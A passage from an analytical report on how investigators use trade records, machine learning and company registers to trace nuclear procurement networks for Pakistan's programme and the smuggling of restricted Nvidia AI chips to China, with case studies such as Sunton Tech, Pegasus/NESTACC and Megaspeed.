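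Coverage of Asia has since improved, and researchers now work with Vietnamese and Malaysian records. A few governments also publish data. Pakistan's tax authority posted the manifests of arriving ships online for free, and a private site made them searchable for a small fee. Commercial access cost more. In 2017, about $100 a month bought ten searches a day of the latest three months of US import records, and a bulk copy of six months of US data could cost $25,000.

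American customs records have gaps that matter for tracing chips. An importer can ask customs to withhold its name for two years at a time without showing that publication would cause harm. For exports, the press may publish the shipper's name and the country of destination but not the consignee. Air cargo records are not public. Two data services, Panjiva and ImportGenius, sued to obtain them, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020) that the disclosure law covers only ships.

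AI chips are valuable enough to ship by air. The Wire China described a US case in which Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. According to court documents, Hao Global told Lenovo the end user was American. A courier then flew the boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Public American shipping data would not show this journey.

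### From a known buyer to unknown ones

The simplest way to use these records is to look up a company that a government has already sanctioned. In 2009 the Wisconsin Project looked up China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which was under a US import ban, and found that it was still making dozens of sales to the US through a subordinate that nobody had publicly identified. The Treasury then added the subordinate to its sanctions list.

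In 2016, C4ADS and the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, traced ships linked to North Korea through their registered owners to a Chinese conglomerate run by a businesswoman named Ma Xiaohong. Trade records from Panjiva showed that one of her companies had done more than $500 million of business with North Korea. They also showed at least two shipments of aluminium oxide, which can protect centrifuges from corrosion. The Treasury sanctioned Ma, and the Justice Department indicted her.

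Both studies began with a suspect and followed its trade. A more ambitious method starts with many known buyers and looks for other companies that buy in the same way. Suppose three firms on the US Entity List buy from the same trading company in Hong Kong. That company's other customers in the same country deserve attention, even though none of them is on any list. C4ADS calls this activity-based analysis because it identifies companies by their pattern of trade rather than by name.

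### Pakistan's suppliers

Pakistan was a good place to try tracing nuclear procurement through trade records because its nuclear programme still buys abroad, governments had named dozens of the programme's purchasing companies, and the country's import records were available. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin and Bukharin, 2020) used more than 4 million Pakistani shipment records covering about four years. A parallel study of India used more than 122 million, and C4ADS held over 750 million records in all.

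The Pakistani data came in 46 files, which the analysts had to convert to a common format. Company names were inconsistent, so they used fuzzy searches, which also return near matches. They also converted every address to map coordinates, which let them find companies that shared premises.

The researchers then compiled a list of 55 "known entities", Pakistani companies that the US or Japanese government had listed for buying on behalf of nuclear facilities not under international inspection. The trade records showed 955 foreign companies that had supplied at least one of them. Adding the other Pakistani companies that bought from those 955 gave a group of 3,080 companies, Pakistani and foreign, connected by 35,872 shipments. On those figures, about 2,070 of the group were Pakistani companies not among the original 55.

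C4ADS had found far too many suppliers to investigate them all, and most probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It therefore focused on 33 "central suppliers", which had sold to two or more of the known entities. About a third were in mainland China, six were in Hong Kong, and others were in the Emirates, the US, Germany, Italy and Singapore. C4ADS studied these suppliers' products, addresses, corporate ties and other Pakistani customers, and identified 46 "high-risk" companies that neither government had listed.

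Selling to two listed firms is weak evidence on its own, because a big distributor of laboratory instruments might do so just by having many customers. The analysts had better evidence against some suppliers in Hong Kong and the Emirates, whose Pakistani trade was almost entirely with known entities, high-risk companies and the military. Some also appeared to have Pakistani owners.

C4ADS then repeated the process starting from the 46 companies and found 54 more foreign suppliers, with a similar spread of locations. Margolin and Bukharin took this similarity as a sign that the two purchasing networks overlap. The similarity is only modest evidence of overlap, because they had chosen the 46 companies for buying from the first group of suppliers.

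### Sunton Tech

The best-documented supplier in *Trick of the Trade* is Sunton Tech (HK) Limited, a Hong Kong company that advertises electronic components. No government had listed it when C4ADS published the report. Trade records show that it sent at least 60 shipments in 2016 and 2017 to a Pakistani company called Integrated Solutions, an alias of an organization that the US listed in 2014 for buying technology for missiles and military drones. Sunton Tech also sent 23 shipments to six other companies that the US listed between December 2016 and March 2020.

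It also supplied two of the 46 unlisted companies. One of them, Innovative Equipment, received at least ten shipments and gave an address it shared with Pakistan's Civil Works Organization. A German court found in 1993 that this organisation bought equipment for A.Q. Khan's laboratory. Another customer, Galaxy Corporation, is a probable front for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, according to Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London.

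In 2017 Sunton Tech also tried to buy ten inclinometers, instruments that measure tilt, from a New York manufacturer. They can help guide missiles, though factories use them too.

There is strong evidence that Sunton Tech supplied Pakistan's military buyers, but weaker evidence that it supplied the nuclear programme. The company's most frequent customer was a missile and drone buyer, and the nuclear link depends on a shared address and a probable front. Some shipments may also have gone to companies before the US listed them. Margolin and Bukharin state that trade data rarely prove a transaction was illegal, because export licences are not public. They presented the 46 companies as risks and accused none of them of breaking the law.

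During the research, BIS added to the Entity List at least six of the companies that C4ADS considered high-risk. That suggests the method was finding the right kind of company, although BIS may have relied on its own information.

The method depends on already knowing some of the buyers. Margolin and Bukharin acknowledge that it is suited to finding unidentified companies within known programmes, and that a wholly secret programme would be much harder to find. It would have been little use for tracing Khan's sales to Libya, which had no publicly listed purchasing companies.

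### Machine learning on trade data

The Pakistani study took a great deal of labour, and C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative spent two years testing whether machine learning could reduce it. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports the results. It does not name the country the data came from, but the 4.3 million records and the lists of known buyers closely resemble the Pakistani data.

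The researchers first searched for product codes that correspond to export-control lists, but found few new suspects because the codes were too broad. They then built two models for different tasks.

One model searched for shipments by companies already on the lists that appeared under unfamiliar versions of their names. Ordinary software can easily match "Big Technology Electronics Company" with "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd.", but may miss "Big Tech Electric". The model also used the importer's address, its trading partners and the goods. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a sequence of simple tests on the data.

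The engineers trained the model using positive-unlabelled learning. They marked shipments by listed companies as positive examples and left the rest unlabelled, since some of those might also be by listed companies under other names. The model found 12,000 additional shipments, up to twice as many as before, and saved analysts about 200 hours.

In one test the analysts received a weekly batch of records for 6,179 new shipments, and the model flagged 46. In about an hour of checking, they found several shipments by known entities that a manual search had missed, and only two false alarms. One ship had carried several of the flagged cargoes. The analysts examined its other shipments and circulated a report within two days of its arrival.

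The random forest performed poorly at discovering new companies, so the team built an autoencoder for that. An autoencoder learns to compress each record into a short code and then reconstruct the original from it, and it makes larger errors on records unlike those it was trained on. The team trained it on every shipment except those of companies with reported links to the country's weapons programme, then ran it on all the data and looked at the shipments with the largest errors.

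The newer method produced 50 new leads, and BIS listed at least four of the companies before the project ended. One lead was a company about half an hour's drive from an enrichment plant, with no trace online or in corporate registers. It had imported lathes, ball bearings, valves and heat exchangers. The earlier method had missed this company because it had no recorded trade with companies that researchers already suspected. The US later acted against two of the company's foreign suppliers for illicit trade.

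Four listings among 50 leads drawn from more than 4 million shipments is a good result, and probably far better than picking importers at random. But the model measures only how unusual a record is, so a hospital's first purchase of an expensive scanner might also score highly. The training data would also have included shipments to any unidentified front companies, which the model may have learned to treat as normal. Arterburn and colleagues do not report how many of the other 46 leads proved innocent.

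By 2021 C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers, in many languages and formats, and keeping them current was expensive. Governments' lists of known buyers are incomplete, partly because officials do not publish everything they know. Governments may also restrict access to trade records or change what the records contain.

*Signals in the Noise* also misstates one figure from the Pakistani study, published within the previous year. It describes all 3,080 companies as new "entities of concern" in Pakistan, but these were companies to check, and the total included the foreign suppliers and the 55 companies already known.

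### Searching for chips by name

Analysts tracing chips can often start from the goods, because "H100" in a shipment's description refers to one product from one maker, while "valve" could describe many different products. They can search the descriptions for restricted models, list the sender and receiver of each matching shipment, and look for companies that import restricted hardware and also export to China.

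C4ADS (2024) and the *New York Times* relied mostly on Chinese purchase notices to investigate Chinese buyers, but C4ADS also found trade records of a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing data-centre servers from Taiwan. The records listed the servers as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same company had sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing. The pattern suggests diversion, but the records do not show that the hardware sent to Beijing was the same hardware imported from Taiwan.

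*Covert Compute*, a larger study that C4ADS (2026) published in September 2026, identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average. One smuggler's customer reportedly paid $400,000 for a single eight-chip H100 server, so most of the shipments were probably small.

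At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 per H100, the whole $13.4 million would have bought about 540 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named a restricted chip, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The 50 shipments are good evidence that the route exists, but they give only a very weak indication of its size.

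In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner examined six shipments of A100s and H100s worth a total of $642,060. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent one lot of eight A100s and one of 16 to Elb International in Hong Kong. All Eyes on Wagner linked both companies to Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. It alleges that the corporate group was evading US controls, and its article includes no response from the companies.

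The Malaysian shipments, in February and March 2025, are harder to interpret. A freight forwarder was listed as the exporter, so the actual supplier remains unknown. One shipment was described as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming graphics cards, and no GeForce H100 exists. All Eyes on Wagner suspects deliberate disguise. A clerk's mistake is also possible, since someone trying to hide an H100 would be unlikely to name it in the description.

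The receiver was a company in Chengdu's high-tech zone, and the investigators found no other trace of it. They suggest that the chips could have benefited a Huawei AI computing centre in the city, but they offer little evidence beyond the location. Shipment records can lead an investigator to a Chinese importer, but tracing the chips further requires another source.

### Checking the value and weight

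When a description is vague, the value and weight may be more informative. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that a smuggled server with eight B200 chips was about the size of a large suitcase, weighed close to 150 kilograms with its packaging, and sold in China for up to about $489,000. That was roughly 50 per cent above the American price, so an exporter's invoice might show something nearer $325,000.

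These figures put the servers' value at about $2,200 to $3,300 a kilogram. A two-kilogram laptop priced at $1,000 is worth $500 a kilogram. A consignment described only as "computer equipment", weighing 1.5 tonnes and declared at $4 million, would be consistent with ten B200 servers but very unusual for office machines. Chips shipped without their servers are worth more per kilogram. Hao Global paid $180,000 for each H100 baseboard, or $22,500 a chip if every board held eight.

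These checks can only narrow the possibilities. Other compact electronics are also expensive for their weight, and one model of server can hold either controlled or uncontrolled chips. Exporters declare the value themselves and may understate it. Even a correctly identified H20 or H200 may have gone to China lawfully, depending on when it was shipped.

### Where the records fail

Product codes are as unhelpful for tracing chips as for tracing centrifuge parts because they are too broad. HS heading 8471, for example, covers computers from laptops to AI servers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has studied the problem for the IAEA, built software that matches codes to controlled goods, but this does not make the codes more specific.

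In its Indian data, C4ADS used public tenders to identify contractors to uninspected nuclear facilities. Of some 124,000 imports by these contractors, about 8 per cent, or some 10,000 shipments, had customs codes corresponding to controlled goods. The analysts did not have time to read each record to confirm which goods were really controlled. One of the 15 largest categories that passed the filter had a label that combined refrigeration compressors with knitted undergarments.

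One remedy is to give sensitive goods their own customs codes, as a group at the University of Hamburg proposed for biological equipment in 2008. This would be harder for AI chips, because governments revise the international codes only about every five years and Nvidia releases new models much more often.

False descriptions are a worse problem. US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies misdeclared shipments of Nvidia GPUs to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. A search by product name can't find such shipments, so the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced came from senders who were open, careless or unaware of the rules.

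Smugglers could write "A100" on customs forms because the controls are American, and a customs officer in Vietnam or India had little reason to stop the shipment. Most governments have their own controls on centrifuge parts, so dealers in those parts have more reason to lie on the forms. If Asian governments begin to enforce the chip rules, accurate labels will probably become rarer, and investigators will find fewer shipments in trade data even if smuggling does not fall.

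China, the final destination, publishes no shipment-level records that could confirm an arrival, so analysts have to rely on the exporting country's data and on the exporter having named the real recipient. Many shipments stop first in Hong Kong or Singapore, where the trail may end at a freight forwarder. Goods that cross a border without a declaration leave no record in either trade.

Assembly also makes chips harder to trace. They may leave one company as components, enter a factory in Taiwan and come out inside servers, with a new sender, weight, value and description. No public record connects the two shipments. Khan's Malaysian supplier caused the same problem by turning aluminium tubes into centrifuge casings, but Albright's group could use the metal dealer's own papers to connect the tubes to the casings.

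Import records can also show that a company bought a lot of hardware without showing where that hardware went. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed denies any illegal deliveries to China, and Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found all the chips in place, according to Thairath, a Thai news outlet.

### Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales

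Totals can mislead even when every figure in them is correct. In early 2025, after China's DeepSeek released a powerful AI model, American officials asked whether the company had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. This seemed plausible because Nvidia had reported 22 per cent of its sales in one period as going to Singapore, a country with fewer than six million citizens and residents and no obvious need for so many chips.

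That percentage reflected where Nvidia billed its customers. In its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry relayed Nvidia's explanation that customers use Singapore offices to buy chips for products going to the US and other Western countries. Nvidia also said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

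The minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament on 18 February that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), from the same ministry). That figure covered the three months ending in October 2024, according to *Singapore buys small amount Nvidia chips official says* (Heijmans, 2025). *Oral reply to SQ 18 Feb 2025* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, compared the 1 per cent directly with the 22 per cent.

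Treating billing as delivery would greatly overstate the number of Nvidia chips shipped to Singapore. Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025, according to the data-chart site Voronoi (2025). At $25,000 each, that would buy almost 950,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025.

The small delivery figure does not settle the matter either. Nvidia put shipments to Singapore that year at less than 2 per cent of revenue, which could still be as much as $2.6 billion. The company and the government had an interest in playing down the problem, and neither could vouch for what every customer did after delivery. The figure would also miss chips that a Singapore company bought, had delivered to Malaysia and sent on from there.

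Billing can also distort individual shipment records. All Eyes on Wagner found records that listed Nvidia's Singapore branch as the supplier of A100s that reached Vietnam and India via Taiwan. A map based only on the supplier field would show these chips leaving Singapore, though they may never have been there.

Nvidia later changed how it assigns revenue to countries. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, the note *Segment Information* uses the country where the customer has its headquarters, and restates earlier years on the same basis. The two methods give quite different breakdowns of the same sales by country.

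| Nvidia revenue, year to January 2025 | By billing location ($ billion) | By customer headquarters ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Under the new method, Singapore disappears from the list and China's total rises by almost $8 billion. Companies with Chinese headquarters must therefore have bought a good deal through offices elsewhere. The total includes products that Nvidia could lawfully sell to them, and some of the hardware may have stayed abroad, so the rise is not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. For example, it estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the latest year came from end customers in the US and Europe.

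## Company registers and hidden owners

Trade records can name a buyer, but to find out who is behind that name, investigators turn to company registers. Most governments keep one, and anyone can usually search it for free or for a small fee. Registers and similar records helped researchers show that two suppliers to Pakistan's nuclear programme were probably one business. Much of what outsiders know about Megaspeed also comes from these records, although they have not established who controls the company.

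### What a register shows

A full register entry gives a company's date of incorporation, former names, registered address, directors, shareholders and company secretary (the officer who handles legal filings). It may also include annual accounts. Singapore's register, run by the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), covers all of this, so reporters could learn a good deal about Megaspeed without speaking to anyone there.

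Other countries publish less. Researchers found managers and licence dates in the United Arab Emirates' register, but used a commercial database for one company's shareholders. In Pakistan, they identified company executives from the members' directory of the Islamabad chamber of commerce.

Even a full register entry may not show who controls a company. Companies supply the information themselves, and officials may not check it. A listed director or shareholder may be a nominee, who lends their name to someone else, often legally. Singapore requires companies to identify the people who control them, but it shares those names only with government agencies.

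### From one company to the next

An investigator starts by copying every detail in a company's register entry and searching for each one elsewhere. The same director, phone number or address may turn up in another company's entry. Outside the register, website registration records may show who set up a company's site, and bidders for public contracts often have to name their local agents. The investigator then repeats the search for each new company found. To find the beneficial owner, the investigator looks up each corporate shareholder in turn, in whichever country it is registered, until reaching a person, a government body or a register that doesn't name shareholders.

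A matching detail is stronger evidence of a link between companies when few others share it. Two companies that give the same mobile number are probably connected. Two with the same company secretary may just use the same accounting firm, since one secretary can serve hundreds of clients. An office tower may house a thousand companies, so a shared room is far better evidence than a shared building.

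An address helped to expose Kepler Corporation, a Pakistani importer that BIS put on the Entity List on 16 March 2020. In a C4ADS blog post that day, Margolin and Bukharin (2020) reported that they had mapped the addresses in Pakistani trade records and found that two companies already listed by the US or Japanese government had also used Kepler's second-floor office in Islamabad. Kepler shared 70 per cent of its foreign suppliers with known buyers for the nuclear or missile programmes, which makes it much less likely that the companies were unrelated tenants of the same office.

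### Pegasus and NESTACC

On the same day BIS listed Pegasus General Trading, in the UAE, and National Engineering Services Trading and Consultancy Company (NESTACC), in Islamabad. According to BIS, Pegasus had tried to obtain American goods for Pakistan's uninspected nuclear programme, misled American officials who came to check on its customers, and falsified documents. BIS did not say the two companies were connected.

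Company records were little help at first. C4ADS found an incorporation date for Pegasus, 23 June 2018, but no shareholders. The date is puzzling because *Sidestepping Sanctions*, a 2023 study by the Wisconsin Project, found that Pegasus had been shipping goods to NESTACC since at least 2014. The company may have registered again under a new licence.

Pegasus's 2018 bid to supply drilling-analysis equipment to Pakistan's state-owned Oil and Gas Development Company was more revealing, because it named NESTACC and its owner, G.Q. Mirza, as local agents. Tender documents are good evidence of this kind of link because a bidder has a reason to give the buyer a contact who will answer. But foreign bidders often appoint independent agents, so the bid doesn't show that the same person controlled Pegasus and NESTACC.

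The website records are better evidence of common control. Mirza had registered NESTACC's site with an email address linked to Pegasus. He had also owned Pegasus's web domain before transferring it to Farman Panah, the company's registered manager. An ordinary agent has little reason to own a supplier's domain. In 2015, one man represented NESTACC at a trade show while reportedly working as a manager at Pegasus. These links strongly suggest that the two companies operated as one, though no public document lists Mirza as an owner of Pegasus.

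Using trade data, Margolin and Bukharin then counted more than 90 shipments from Pegasus to NESTACC between 2016 and January 2020, including pressure gauges, graphite and frequency inverters, all of which have possible nuclear or military uses. NESTACC's website listed customers linked to the weapons programme. This evidence does not establish where any particular gauge ended up, and the Wisconsin Project wrote only that some of the goods "may have been diverted". C4ADS published its analysis on the day of the listing, so BIS's decision is weaker confirmation than if C4ADS had named the companies beforehand.

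### Replacements for listed companies

The register was most useful after BIS listed Pegasus, when its dates helped the Wisconsin Project follow the business through a series of new companies. Odyssey General Trading, with Panah as a shareholder, obtained its UAE licence in May 2020, two months after the listing. By September it was shipping to NESTACC.

In Pakistan, a company called Genesis took over NESTACC's role. Mirza was an executive at both companies, and Genesis imported goods to the same address. Starting in April 2021, Genesis received more than 80 shipments from Odyssey, which was its only supplier for the first year. BIS listed Odyssey in February 2022. A third UAE company, Taantu, was incorporated that March and sent Genesis more than 40 shipments between July and December.

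The case against Taantu is circumstantial, since the Wisconsin Project did not report a shared director or shareholder. The project relied on the date, on trade data in which Genesis was Taantu's only customer, and on a web server in Pakistan that hosted Taantu's site along with those of NESTACC, Odyssey and Genesis. The three together are probably not a coincidence, though any one of them might be.

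As of June 2023, BIS had listed neither Genesis nor Taantu. The Wisconsin Project recommended that BIS concentrate on the individuals behind such companies, because Mirza and his associates could set up a new company faster than BIS could list it.

### Megaspeed in the Singapore register

Megaspeed's entry also shows that its name and owners changed. The table draws mainly on Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026), a Straits Times report based on ACRA records. The incorporation date comes from AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The 2022 asset figure comes from Tatlow and Feng's *Megaspeed's megafast money* (2026), which takes it from Hong Kong media reports of the Singapore records.

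| Date | Change or figure |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Incorporation under the name 7Road International |
| 2022 | Total assets of $75 |
| March 2023 | New name, Megaspeed; Huang Le Limited becomes the owner and Alice Huang a director |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a new company, becomes sole shareholder; Huang's directorship ends |
| 2023 accounts | Total assets of $32.9 million |
| 2024 accounts | Total assets of almost $3 billion |
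| April 2026 | Swiftdata moves its registered address |

Megaspeed was formed in 2015, although press accounts often date it from 2023. It originally shared a name with 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In 2022 it had $75 in assets and was almost certainly dormant. New owners often take over a dormant company because it is quicker than forming one, so the reuse of Megaspeed does not prove anything improper.

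The register is a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the board in November 2023, but she was Megaspeed's chief executive when American investigators interviewed her in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says she left the company that August. Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities found insufficient evidence that she had made false declarations about server purchases, but barred her from returning because she had given the police inaccurate information.

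Tan Yong Pong is now the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. A US senator's letter about Megaspeed names its chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai. They may be the same man, but Tan is one of the most common surnames in Singapore, so an investigator would want a matching identity number or date of birth before concluding that they are.

### Where the money came from

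Megaspeed's liabilities grew almost as much as its assets, from $22.9 million in 2023 to nearly $3 billion in 2024, so it bought its hardware almost entirely with other people's money. Lenders and suppliers can have great influence over such a company without owning shares, and a shareholder list will not reveal them.

Megaspeed's revenue for 2024 was $294.3 million, about a tenth of its assets. That is roughly what one might expect of a company that rents out servers and bought most of them that year. A company that had secretly resold the servers would need to hide the sales and keep listing hardware it no longer had. Auditors gave Megaspeed's accounts their most favourable opinion, which is some evidence that the accounts are accurate, though auditors do not necessarily inspect every server. Megaspeed has published no accounts for 2025.

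The short seller Culper Research alleges that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, secretly financed Megaspeed, according to Benzinga's *Tip of the Iceberg*. Culper stands to profit if Nvidia's share price falls, so its claim needs support from documents or from someone with less at stake.

### Links to China

Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a web of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* similarly reports that 7Road set up its Singapore entity with Chinese government money. The *TIME* article calls the investment "historical", and according to the register, Megaspeed passed to a new owner in March 2023, before it bought most of its chips. Chinese state funds also hold stakes in many technology companies, and a former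 investor in a former parent may have no control today. But a register records share transfers and doesn't show whether the old owners gave up control.

In *Covert Compute*, C4ADS examined Megaspeed's current owners and concluded that the company has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. C4ADS has long experience with corporate records, but its conclusion was cautious, and it did not name a Chinese company as being in control.

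Ownership has legal consequences because the chip rules also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were a company in Shanghai, its imports into Malaysia would have needed licences even if every server had stayed there. The same rule might not apply if the owner were a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, so knowing that an owner is "Chinese" is not enough to establish whether a sale was lawful.

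Having Chinese customers does not prove that a company is smuggling chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips through an Indonesian company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* described the arrangement as legal. The rule of November 2026 restricts larger rentals of this kind, but many of the disputed purchases were made before it.

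Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and maintains that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it. According to *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026), the company said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also called the diversion claims "debunked". But the US Department of Justice (2026) was still investigating in November 2026, and Megaspeed has since opened an internal inquiry.

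BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List that month. The entry gives 7Road International as an alias, so a seller who screens customers by that name will now find the listing. Bot Mutiny points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any occurred. The rule also covers Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

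### Visiting the registered address

A company register gives an address that reporters can visit. When Liang went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm had occupied it for more than four years. The firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata and thought someone had used the address without the firm's knowledge.

The register suggests carelessness rather than a deliberate disguise. Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the design firm all have the same company secretary, who may have used one client's address for another. That wouldn't connect the design firm to the chip trade. Holding companies often have no office of their own, because all they do is own shares.

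In October 2025, the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* drew public attention to Megaspeed's offices in Singapore and Malaysia. According to a summary in a letter from Senator Cotton's office, the article described near-empty offices where the few employees rarely saw the executives, most of whom worked from China. This is surprising for a company whose purchases, according to the letter, had amounted to nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales the previous year.

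When Agence France-Presse reporters visited the Singapore office in November 2026, they found locked doors and no staff, and neighbours said nobody had come or gone for months. The Thai company's address was a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) cited Megaspeed's unusual footprint as a reason to ask whether the company was a front for the Chinese government.

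An empty office is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that a company is a front. Megaspeed, a cloud company, rented space for its machines in data centres that other companies ran, so it may not have needed many staff. The 2026 visits are even weaker evidence. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and a company under investigation that can no longer buy stock might well have emptied its offices, whether or not it had been a front. The *Times* report is more useful because it describes the company closer to the time it was buying.

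### Two Nvidia customers in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November, identified two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers based in the United States, RiCloud AI and Aivres. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026).

RiCloud, in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that Nvidia made RiCloud a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated. Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as US sales in its filings. Even a breakdown of sales by customer headquarters can therefore hide a foreign parent.

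CBS also questioned some of RiCloud's customers. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 Nvidia B300 servers to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer, for $120 million, almost 200 times the importer's profit of $609,000 the year before. The importer must have had outside finance or a customer of its own waiting for the servers. That customer could be Chinese, or the importer could be one of many small companies trying to get into AI, but the lease alone does not show which. American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a Russian summary of the investigation.

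Aivres has clearer links to a restricted company. It was called Inspur until the US put its Chinese parent, also called Inspur, on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list and has Nvidia's highest partner status. Between April 2024 and February 2026 it exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, according to a *New York Times* analysis, cited by CBS, of trade records. *Kommersant* names Megaspeed and another cloud company in Malaysia, Aolani, as the recipients.

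A company has an obvious commercial reason to change its name after its parent is listed, though the change may look like concealment. Customers who screen for "Inspur" would otherwise turn away a company they can lawfully deal with. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close the gap between parents and subsidiaries with a rule extending its controls to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the rule that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

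Nvidia can sell to a Californian company without an export licence because the goods have not left the country. A licence may be needed when Aivres ships the servers abroad, and for those sent to Megaspeed, whether one was needed depends partly on who ultimately owned Megaspeed. The Californian records alone therefore cannot show whether the $3 billion trade was lawful. Faisal notes that CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

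### Why the same clues mean less for chips

The Pakistani companies were small and looked suspicious mainly because governments had already named their customers. A trading firm that sells frequency inverters and graphite to one Islamabad address also has few innocent reasons to close and reappear under another name. Researchers could also see in Pakistan's past import records that Odyssey started shipping to NESTACC in the months after BIS listed Pegasus.

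Chip investigators have less of a baseline for judging whether a new company is suspicious. The AI server rental business has grown so quickly that many honest companies are new, deeply in debt and thinly staffed. A centrifuge parts dealer incorporated ten weeks before its first major deal would be alarming, but a company incorporated ten weeks before it became an Nvidia partner may just be a subsidiary that a wealthy parent set up to buy chips. A company's customers are also weaker evidence, because private Chinese AI companies are ordinary customers for computing power, whereas Khan Research Laboratories is not an ordinary customer for graphite.

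The size of the purchases gives chip investigators one advantage. Mirza's associates could replace a trading company for the price of a licence and a website, but a buyer of $3 billion in servers needs lenders, data-centre space and a supplier willing to deliver. Those dealings leave contracts and witnesses, and a successor to Megaspeed would have to repeat them all. Investigators could watch the Singapore register for new companies with the same officers, much as the Wisconsin Project did in the Emirates. They would need to choose carefully which officers to follow, since a search for Swiftdata's secretary also turns up an interior designer.

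## Resellers, purchase notices and chips seen in China

Shipment records and company registers mostly show how chips leave the lawful supply chain. Reporters have also investigated sales within China, by asking dealers there what they sell and by reading what Chinese buyers publish or file about their purchases. This evidence can show that restricted chips are in China, which export records rarely do, but it is less useful for showing how the chips got there and, often, when they arrived.

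### Why the sellers talk

A reporter can look for dealers in restricted chips as a customer would, by searching online marketplaces or walking around the electronics markets of Shenzhen. Dealers need clients, and because resale is legal in China, they risk little by answering a stranger's questions. Khan's suppliers, by contrast, mostly talked after police had started asking questions.

However, dealers who think they may be talking to a customer have reason to exaggerate their stock. They may advertise chips they would order only after taking a deposit, and several dealers may offer the same consignment. Interviews are therefore good evidence of a market's existence and prices, but poor evidence of how many chips are sold.

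### Three investigations in 2024

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them directly, according to Epoch AI. Many dealt in dozens of chips a month. The *Journal* gave no clear total, and the offers alone don't show how many chips were delivered.

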